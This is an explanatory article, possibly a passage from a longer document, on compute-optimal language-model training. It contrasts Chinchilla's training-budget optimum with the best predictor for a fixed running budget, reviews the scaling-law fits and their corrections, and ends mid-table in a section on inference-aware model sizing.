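# Compute-optimal training and the best predictor for a fixed running budget

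## Two different meanings of "optimal" under a compute budget

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers train it by tuning the adjustable numbers in a network on a very large body of text. Training takes a lot of computation, so researchers have studied how to get the best model from a given amount, and they call the result "compute-optimal". The standard example is DeepMind's Chinchilla. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated which model size would make the best use of a fixed amount of training computation, then trained Chinchilla at roughly that size.

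Hoffmann and colleagues used "optimal" in a narrow sense. They asked how to divide training computation between a bigger network and more text, not whether another program that needs no more computation to run than Chinchilla could predict text better. Their evidence doesn't show that a "near-optimal" model is close to the best predictor for its running budget, though readers can easily take the term that way.

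### Tokens, parameters and log loss

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks drawn from a fixed list. Chinchilla's list has 32,000 entries, so at each position in a text the model produces 32,000 probabilities that add up to one. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

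The usual score for such a model is its log loss. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take minus the logarithm of it, and average over a long text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. Loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero, while one that spread its probability evenly over Chinchilla's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric average, because the loss adds up logarithms).

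Zero loss is not a realistic target, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A predictor that puts 90% on heads averages a loss of 0.47 bits per toss. One that puts 50% on heads averages 1 bit, and one that puts 99% on heads averages 0.68 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits on each tail. The coin's entropy is 0.47 bits, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve.

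Text also has an entropy, although nobody can calculate it as one can for a coin. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected log loss on a given source when computation is unlimited, and that loss equals the entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues describe this loss as the "entropy of natural text". In their formal set-up, a predictor sees only a limited number of earlier tokens, so the lowest possible loss depends on that limit as well as on the text. A model's excess loss is its log loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor on the same data.

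A claim of near-optimality depends on excess loss, and raw loss can be a poor guide to it. On The Pile, a public collection of texts that researchers use for testing, Chinchilla scores 0.337 bits per byte on computer code and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. (Bits per byte is log loss divided by the number of bytes in the text, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers.) Without knowing the floor for each source, we can't tell whether Chinchilla is worse at the mathematics or the mathematics is just harder for anyone to predict.

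That definition also assumes unlimited computation. Suppose a document gives a 600-digit number and then its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so the Bayes-optimal predictor predicts them with certainty and they add nothing to the entropy. But no publicly known program can factor a number of that size in a practical amount of time. A predictor's loss can therefore be well above the entropy of its source even when the predictor is as good as its computing budget allows, so any useful standard for real models has to specify the budget.

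### What training and running cost

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Computers usually store non-whole numbers in floating-point format, as digits of fixed precision and an exponent that scales them. The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Machine-learning papers mostly count additions and multiplications. As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N of these operations per token when someone uses it and about 6N per token in training.

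*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that the 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition the network performs with each active parameter to process a token. Training takes three times as many operations because it also requires a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total for N parameters and D training tokens is therefore about 6ND.

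*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), from which later work took the 6N rule, gives a longer formula for the forward pass of a transformer, the network design behind Chinchilla and most other large language models:

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d_{\text{model}}$$

The extra term is the compute used by attention, the step in which the network compares the current token with earlier ones. It grows with the number of layers, the width of the network (d_model) and the length of the context (n_ctx). Chinchilla has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so a context of 2,000 tokens would add about 2% to the 2N. At around 107,000 tokens, the attention term would equal 2N, and the short rule would count only half the compute.

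The rule is accurate for training runs on short contexts. Hoffmann and colleagues' detailed counts for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. In the fuller formula of *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the corrections for context and vocabulary shrink relative to 2N as the model grows, so the rule is least accurate for small models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the same factors of 2 and 6. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) point out in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N must be the number of parameters used for that token.

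Chinchilla uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, operations. Running it takes about 2 × 70 billion, or 140 billion, operations per token. At two bytes each, the precision DeepMind used in training, the parameters alone fill 140 gigabytes of memory.

### The training problem and the running problem

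Those two costs lead to two optimization problems, which deserve separate names.

In the training problem, a developer has a fixed number of training operations, C. In the words of Hoffmann and colleagues, one often knows in advance "how many accelerators are available and for how long". The developer wants the lowest loss that C can buy:

$$N_{\text{opt}}(C),\, D_{\text{opt}}(C) = \underset{N,D\ \text{with}\ \mathrm{FLOPs}(N,D)=C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ L(N,D)$$

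Here L(N, D) is the log loss of a model of size N after D tokens of training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) specifies that this loss is an expected value over the training data and the randomness of the training procedure. A model whose size and token count solve the problem is training-compute-optimal.

Once C is fixed, choosing N also settles D, because 6ND has to equal C. The options range from small models trained on a lot of text to large models trained on little. The recipe fixes everything else, including the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters), the schedule and the mixture of data. Hoffmann and colleagues report that they varied only model size and the number of training steps, and took settings such as the learning rate, batch size and width-to-depth ratio from earlier work and rules of thumb. *xLSTM Scaling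 Laws* (2025) likewise ties the best number of tokens per parameter to a fixed class of model and a fixed distribution of training data.

The running problem fixes a running budget, which is the operations and memory allowed per token or per answer, and sets no limit on training. The bounded-optimal predictor is the program with the lowest expected log loss among all programs that fit this budget on a particular machine. These include every parameter setting of every network that is small enough, whether or not any known training method would find it, and programs that are not neural networks. The idea comes from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), which defines a bounded-optimal agent as one whose program does best among all those its machine can run.

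| | Training problem | Running problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Training operations | Operations and memory for each use |
| Minimized | Expected log loss | Expected log loss |
| Searched over | Model size and token count, within one recipe | Every program that fits the budget on a given machine |
| Who pays | The developer, once | Whoever runs the model, at every use |
| Left out of the bill | The cost of running the model | The cost of finding the program |
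| With Chinchilla's figures | 5.9 × 10²³ operations in total | 140 billion operations per token, 140 gigabytes |

Much of the confusion comes from what each problem leaves out, as the "left out" row shows. The training problem does not count the computation needed to run the model afterwards, which can exceed the computation used to train it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a Google estimate that running models accounted for 60% of the company's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. The running problem leaves out the computation needed to find the predictor, so a predictor can be the solution even if finding it would take more computation than anyone will ever have.

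Chinchilla is an approximate answer to one instance of the training problem. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for the same training budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion, partly for reasons of data and computing efficiency, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. That is good evidence that 70 billion parameters is a better choice than 280 billion for this budget and recipe. It is weaker evidence that 70 billion is the best choice, and no evidence about programs outside the recipe.

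The same paper also gives a reason to think that Chinchilla does not solve the running problem for its own running budget. If its 70 billion parameters were trained on 2.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, the model would still use 140 billion operations per token when run, but its loss should be lower, provided the extra text is fresh and of similar quality. Hoffmann and colleagues agree with earlier work that a developer who wants to be compute-optimal should not train a large model to its lowest possible loss, since past some point the operations would reduce the loss more in a bigger network. Stopping early is right for the training problem but wrong for the running problem. A model trained on more tokens per parameter than is optimal for the training problem is usually called "overtrained", but the extra training helps anyone whose concern is the compute needed to run the model.

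Four losses on the same source therefore stand in a fixed order:

$$L_{\text{Bayes-optimal}} \;\le\; L_{\text{bounded-optimal}} \;\le\; L_{\text{best 70B transformer}} \;\le\; L_{\text{Chinchilla}}$$

The middle step holds because 70-billion-parameter transformers of Chinchilla's design are among the programs that fit Chinchilla's running budget, and the last step holds because Chinchilla is one such transformer. The differences could be a hundredth of a nat or half a nat, and we can't determine which from this ordering, even knowing that Chinchilla is training-compute-optimal.

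### How to judge a claim that a model is optimal

The order of the questions matters, because each one depends on the answer to the one before.

1. Name the budget. "Compute-optimal" alone does not identify it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues separate three budgets that appear under that word in the literature: training, running, and the two together. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) the compute-optimal model is the one that reaches a given loss with the fewest operations for training and use combined, so a Chinchilla-style model fails the test. For a running budget, one should also ask whether it applies per token or per answer. An allowance of 140 trillion operations buys 1,000 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model or 10,000 from a model a tenth of its size.

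2. Name the set searched. A model can be the best of the sizes that one laboratory tried, the best that one recipe can produce, or the best of all programs that fit. Most published work on running budgets compares existing trained models of different sizes, so even there "optimal" usually means the best of a fairly short list.

3. Find the optimum, or say what stands in the way. For the training problem a developer can train a range of small models and extrapolate, with the usual risks of extrapolation. For the running problem nobody can try all the programs. Russell and Subramanian managed a proof in a simple case modelled on a mail-sorting machine: they specified the environment and the payoff, then the class of machines, then a way to construct the program, and then proved that the construction succeeds. With ordinary text the trouble starts at the beginning of that list, since nobody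 can write down the source.

4. Estimate the distance. For a model like Chinchilla the distance to the bounded-optimal predictor has two parts. The undertraining gap is the loss the model would shed if its developers trained the same recipe and size on unlimited data. The recipe gap is the loss that remains between that fully trained model and the bounded-optimal predictor for the same running budget. Developers can estimate the undertraining gap by extrapolating from their own training runs. The recipe gap is much harder to pin down, because it depends on programs that nobody has written.

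5. See which optimum the argument needs. If the claim is that a laboratory spent its training budget well, the training problem is the right one and Chinchilla's record supports it. If the claim is that no program of the same running cost could predict much better, only the running problem will do. And an argument that starts from a model being close to an ideal reasoner, with no budget mentioned, needs the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is further away than either.

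## Dividing a training budget between model size and data

Of the two problems, researchers know how to solve the training problem, at least approximately. Hoffmann and colleagues set out the usual procedure in the Chinchilla paper (2022), which is to train many small models, fit curves to their losses, and extrapolate to the large model's budget. Researchers still use it. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more accurate formula for the loss, starting from the one in the Chinchilla paper.

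Before 2022, developers had roughly followed different advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as the training budget to the power 0.73, and the best token count as the budget to the power 0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the computation would build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 300 billion tokens, as many as DeepMind later used for the larger Gopher. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

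### Three estimates of the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best model size for a given training budget in three ways.

One estimate uses training curves. The team trained each of several model sizes in four runs of different lengths and tracked the loss as the operations accumulated. At 1,500 values of the budget $C$, they noted which model had the lowest loss so far. These points form the lower edge of all the curves, and power laws fitted to them give a best model size and a best token count that are both proportional to $C^{0.50}$.

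Another method holds the budget fixed. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, the team trained models of many sizes and gave each one just enough tokens to use up the budget. At each budget, the losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, because the smallest models are too small to predict the text well and the largest have seen too little of it. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and then fitted power laws to the lowest points. The best model size grew as the budget to the power 0.49, and the number of tokens as the budget to the power 0.51.

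The remaining estimate fits a single formula to the final losses of all these runs and then minimizes it. It gave 0.46 and 0.54.

All three methods gave exponents near one half, so with ten times the computation, model size and token count should each grow about 3.2 times. For Gopher's budget, the estimated best model size was 67 billion parameters from the training curves, 63 billion from the valleys and 40 billion from the formula.

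These are long extrapolations. The largest of the nine budgets was about 1/200 of what Chinchilla took to train, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at full scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. They did test their rule directly against Kaplan's older one, at a much smaller scale. For 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's rule gives about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gives about 2.9 billion. They trained one model near each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

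Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher comes from better training methods rather than from a better split of the budget. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer optimizer, AdamW, and kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters during training. When DeepMind tested both set-ups on a model of 680 million parameters, the newer one clearly performed better.

### What the terms of the formula mean

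The formula from the third estimate has become the standard way to describe these results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N and D are the model size and token count, as before, and the other five symbols are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fit to the observed losses. They interpret E as the entropy of text (a later section covers whether the fitted number can be called that). They interpret the size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, as the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters. They attribute the data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, to incomplete training, since a real run takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

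They get there by splitting the loss in a way that is true of any model. Let f* be the Bayes-optimal predictor, f_N the best possible transformer with N parameters, and f_{N,D} the model that training on D tokens produces. Then

$$L(f_{N,D}) = L(f^*) + \big[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\big] + \big[L(f_{N,D}) - L(f_N)\big]$$

because the extra terms cancel. The formula adds assumptions to this identity: that each bracket is a power law, and that the last one depends only on the number of tokens and not on the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues support these with theory from simpler settings. For networks with two layers, the size shortfall should shrink as $1/N^{1/2}$, and for training methods of this general type the rate of convergence should not depend on how many parameters there are. Their fitted exponents were lower than a half, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, and they wrote that future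 models and training methods should try to raise them.

f_N is the best setting of N parameters, whether or not any training run would find it. But the fit uses only the losses of trained models, so the fitted E and size term describe the loss that this kind of training approaches as the amount of text grows without limit. If training always fell short of the best parameters by some amount, even with endless text, the fit would include that shortfall in E or the size term, with no way to detect it from the data. The size term is therefore a poor guide to the recipe gap, the distance between the fully trained model and the bounded-optimal predictor.

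### Working out the optimum

The best split follows from the formula with a little calculus. If training takes 6ND operations and the budget is C, then D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives the condition for the optimum:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

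To see why, suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger. The size term falls by about α percent of its value. The budget now pays for 1% fewer tokens, so the data term rises by about β percent of its value. At the best size the gain and the loss cancel. Solving for N and D gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

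When α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of the budget and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant.

Both terms are positive at the optimum, and the condition fixes the ratio of the size term to the data term at β/α, whatever the budget. Training a training-compute-optimal model on more data would therefore always lower its loss further. A bigger budget shrinks the data term but doesn't change its share of the two terms' sum.

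To put numbers on this we need the constants, and the ones in the Chinchilla paper are wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the paper by reading the position of each point for size and compute and its colour for loss, which is accurate to about 0.01 nats. They dropped five outlying runs and fitted the same formula to the other 240. The result was quite different from the original:

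| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Size term at 70 billion parameters | 0.085 nats | 0.081 nats |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 nats | 0.075 nats |
| Best size for Chinchilla's budget | 41 billion | 73 billion |
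| Tokens per parameter at that size | 59 | 18 |

The last four rows are calculated from the constants. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's expected loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats. The two sides of the optimum condition are 0.348 × 0.081 = 0.028 and 0.366 × 0.075 = 0.028, so Chinchilla is almost exactly at the optimum.

The total above E is 0.157 nats. Nearly half of it, 0.075 nats, is the data term, which is a first estimate of Chinchilla's undertraining gap from the previous section. The original constants would make that gap almost twice as large and put the floor 0.12 nats lower, though the two fits agree fairly well on the loss of Chinchilla itself (1.92 against 1.97). So a formula can match the losses of real models closely and still give an unreliable estimate of how far they are from the limit.

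### How fast the remaining loss falls

If a developer always picks the best split, substituting N_opt and D_opt back into the formula gives

$$L_{\text{opt}}(C) - E \;\propto\; C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

With the refitted constants, the loss above E is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.178. Ten times the computation therefore leaves 66% of that loss. A developer with ten times Chinchilla's budget would reduce it from 0.157 nats to about 0.104. Halving it takes about 49 times the computation, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 400,000 times.

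The rate is uncertain. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve of the same type to smaller runs with their own tuning and got an exponent of about −0.1. At that rate, ten times the computation removes only a fifth.

Loss falls so slowly with added computation that a split with nearly the lowest loss can still waste many operations. Suppose a developer with Chinchilla's budget had trusted the original constants and trained 41 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. By the refitted formula, the loss would be only 0.003 nats above the best possible for that budget, but making up the difference would take about 13% more computation. Gopher was much further from the best split. The formula puts its loss about 0.026 nats above Chinchilla's, and a model with the best split could have matched Gopher with half the training operations. Savings of this size are why the split matters so much to the people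 who pay for training, but the improvement in loss is small next to the 0.157 nats that remain when the split is right.

### Why Kaplan's estimate was different

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the disagreement with Kaplan came largely from the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually towards the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so a model they scored early in its run had not yet taken the smaller final steps. Its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule of the right length, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

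This turned out to be a minor cause. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result with 16 model sizes between 5 million and 901 million parameters, then corrected the set-up step by step. On one of their two datasets, a collection of web text called RefinedWeb, the exponent for model size moved as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent of model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
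|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the cost of the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but in the smallest ones the layer accounts for about 90% of the operations. Small models therefore seemed to need much less compute than they did, so they appeared optimal at low budgets, and the best model size seemed to rise steeply as the budget grew.

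The warm-up biased the result in the same direction. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and many of the small models had a best total token count below or close to that, so they needed extra text just to finish the warm-up. Kaplan's batches, the groups of tokens processed before each parameter update, held about 524,000 tokens, so small models trained for only a few hundred steps at their best token count. Kaplan and colleagues corrected for the small number of steps, which lowered their figure from 0.88 to 0.73.

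With everything tuned, Porian and colleagues got Hoffmann's exponent even without the decay. The model size they predicted to be best for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had counted a model's parameters without the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. In models with fewer than about 10 million other parameters, this table is larger than the rest of the network. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula as given, restated it using Kaplan's way of counting, and simulated training runs across Kaplan's range of model sizes. A power law fitted to the simulated runs had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

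The simulation assumes the Chinchilla formula and shows that Kaplan's number would follow from it, so the simulation isn't separate evidence for the formula. Pearce and Song also trained five real models, which do provide separate evidence, though the largest had only 4.6 million parameters. They found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

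Kaplan's formula also had no floor. It treated the whole loss as a power law in computation, with an exponent of about −0.057, which implies that loss approaches zero as computation grows. Pearce and Song recommend including a floor and counting all parameters and all computation.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

Rounding was one of two sources of error in the original Chinchilla constants. The paper printed the data exponent as 0.28, but the fitted value was 0.2849, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source files. The missing digits matter because D, the number of training tokens, is so large. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too big.

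The other source was the software that searched for the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers met the software's stopping condition too early. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

The paper itself contained warning signs. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the formula gave an optimum of about 4.1 trillion tokens, while the two other methods gave 1.5 and 1.7 trillion. The reported confidence interval for the exponent of model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. After the refit, the formula agrees with the other two methods at around 20 tokens per parameter.

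The refit has problems of its own. In the table, the standard error for B is more than half as large as B. Raising B and β together gives nearly the same curve over the range of the data, so the fit can't estimate either precisely. Adding back the five outlying runs, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, moves B from 2,085 to 12,530 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. The recommended ratio changes much less, to about 26 tokens per parameter. But when Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated to budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, they found that any ratio between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

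Learning-rate schedules can distort the constants too. In Hoffmann's experiments, models did clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run hardly changes the best split but lowers the loss substantially, and more so at larger budgets. The schedule therefore matters little for choosing a model size, but it matters a good deal for reading E or the data term off the fitted curve, because a bad schedule adds loss that doesn't come from too few parameters or too little text.

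The constants also depend on the source of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the valley method on ordinary web pages and on computer code, and got exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. The recommended sizes for Gopher's budget were 73 billion and 59 billion parameters, not far from the original. But losses on the code were mostly below 1 nat, while those on the main mixture were 2 nats or more, so a value of E fitted to one kind of text doesn't apply to another.

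They also warned that the result holds only while the model sees each text no more than once. Chinchilla's training broke that condition slightly, since its 1.4 trillion tokens included the main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. Repetition may explain a later disagreement. DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on a dataset of about 30 billion tokens and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs went through it more than once.

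### How sturdy is the ratio of 20?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined another weak point, the parameter counts. The Chinchilla paper lists each model's size and dimensions, but a standard formula applied to the dimensions gives a different size for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. A slightly altered formula matches 44 of the 50. Using the data and code from Besiroglu and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law with the listed sizes and with the sizes from each formula. The optimum stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter in all three fits, and it changed least with budget when they used the standard formula.

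They then put errors into the sizes on purpose, to see how bad the counts could get before the conclusion changed:

- Multiplying every size by the same factor shifted the best ratio but left it constant across budgets.
- Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters from every model tilted the trend. The best number of tokens per parameter then rose or fell with the budget.
- Stretching or squeezing the range of sizes, so that large models looked larger and small ones smaller or the reverse, also tilted it.
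- Random errors mostly widened the uncertainty, by about a factor of ten in the worst cases, and pushed the estimated ratio up.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can keep relying on the Chinchilla rule. That conclusion seems fair for choosing a model's size, because the errors they had to introduce were large. For example, the added constants reached about 40 million parameters, when the smallest model in the set had only 42 million.

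The floor was less stable, with the fitted E rising from 1.565 to 1.897 across those added constants. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a gentle rise, and as a percentage of the loss it is. But the range is 0.33 nats, twice the gap between Chinchilla and the floor in the refitted formula. The stability of the ratio is therefore little help in estimating how far a model is from the limit.

All of these tests also keep the formula fixed, and the formula may be wrong. It adds the size term to the data term, which implies that doubling the text reduces the loss by the same number of nats for a tiny model as for a huge one. Videau and colleagues checked this on 404 training runs from an earlier project and found instead that scaling size and data together reduced the loss by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the range, but its errors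 grew to several percent for models with far too much or far too little text for their size.

They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding the floor:

$$L = E + \big(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\big)^{k}$$

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value lets size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's formula. On held-out runs inside the range of the data, the average error fell from about 0.8% to 0.4%. For runs well beyond that range, it fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own set of 134 runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the earlier project's data. An error of 5% in a loss near 2 nats is 0.1 nats, about two thirds of Chinchilla's estimated distance from the floor.

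The condition for the optimum stays the same under the new formula, because the split that minimizes the sum also minimizes any positive power of it. But the fitted constants differ, so the best split does too. Videau and colleagues report that the two formulas give increasingly different values for the best number of tokens per parameter as budgets grow, with a 100-fold difference at the scale of today's largest training runs. Their models had at most 25 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation, though they say their formula follows the measured trend more closely. Several methods and a successful large model support the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, but at budgets hundreds of times larger the figure depends on the choice of formula.

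### What the result claims

Chinchilla, with about 70 billion parameters, is close to the best transformer that DeepMind could have trained with the same recipe and mixture of text in about 6 × 10²³ operations. The evidence is good. Three methods agree once the formula is fitted properly, Porian and colleagues arrived at nearly the same size with a different recipe and different data, and the loss changes so slowly near the best size that a moderate error in size raises it by a few thousandths of a nat.

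The search behind L(N, D) was narrow, however, so it may not be the lowest loss that any model of size N could reach with D tokens. Porian and colleagues note that L(N, D) would ideally reflect the best architecture and training method at each point, but that they tried only one configuration. Hoffmann and colleagues did much the same. A better recipe lowers the loss at every point and can change which model size is best for a given training budget. For instance, tuning the optimizer cut the loss by up to 0.5 nats in Porian's smallest runs, far more than any choice of model size would have saved at Chinchilla's scale.

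The result also concerns only the loss on text like the training text, which Porian and colleagues list as a limitation because people usually want a model for its abilities. It also leaves out the cost of running the model, so a developer who plans to use Chinchilla many times might still want to pay to train it on more text, which could lower the loss by up to 0.075 nats.

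## Choosing model size when running the model also costs compute

The compute needed to run a model depends on its size, not on how much text it was trained on. So a model smaller than Chinchilla, trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, can reach the same loss and use less compute for training and running combined, if people use it enough.

### Adding use to the bill

Sardana, Portes and colleagues set out this version of the problem in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. Instead of fixing the training budget, they fixed the loss, at some value ℓ, and looked for the model that reaches it with the fewest operations for training and use combined. If S is the number of tokens the model will process in use, counting both prompts and answers, the problem is

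$$\min_{N,D}\; 6ND + 2NS \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(N,D) = \ell$$

They assume that the developer can estimate S before training, and that two models with the same loss would get the same amount of use. They also prove that no general closed-form solution exists, so they solve the problem numerically. The condition that the solution satisfies is still easy to read:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1 + \frac{S}{3D}\right)$$

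The bracket is total compute divided by training compute, because 2NS divided by 6ND is S/3D. If nobody uses the model, the bracket is 1 and the condition is the same as in the previous section. If running the model takes as much compute as training it, the bracket is 2, and the size term should be about twice the data term instead of about equal to it. A smaller model reduces the compute for both training and running, while the extra text it then needs adds only to training.

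In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text would save 28% of the operations. With light use, the correction is small. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more text.

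Accounting for the compute used to run a model matters more when minimizing money than when minimizing operations. Training typically runs chips at 40% to 60% of their peak speed, but generating text can use as little as 1%, because the model produces its answer one token at a time and the chip spends most of that time waiting for memory. Sardana and colleagues estimated the operations and money needed to train a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and use it for 2 trillion tokens, or about 7 billion requests. It needed 1.3% more operations than the model size that required the fewest, but cost 36% more than the cheapest one.

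In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) object that nobody can know how many tokens a model will process in use before it exists. They prefer to set limits on model size, training data and response time, and look for the lowest loss within those limits. This is closer to the problem of finding the best predictor for a fixed running budget.

### A 20-billion-parameter match for Chinchilla

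Those examples use the original Chinchilla constants. With the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's expected loss is 0.157 nats above the fitted floor. A model with 20 billion parameters has a size term of 0.126 nats, so matching Chinchilla's loss leaves 0.031 nats for the data term. Solving $B/D^{\beta} = 0.031$ gives about 16 trillion training tokens, or roughly 800 per parameter.

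Training this model would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, 3.3 times as many as Chinchilla took. Running it would take 40 billion operations per token, 3.5 times fewer than Chinchilla's 140 billion. The smaller model needs about 1.36 × 10²⁴ more operations for training but 10¹¹ fewer for each token, so its total compute falls below Chinchilla's after roughly 14 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, a service would reach 14 trillion tokens in about four and a half months.

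The same calculation works for other sizes. Every model in this table has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Operations per token of use | Breaks even with 70 billion after | Cheapest choice if use is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion | | under 1 trillion tokens |
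| 40 billion | 2.9 trillion | 72 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 80 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
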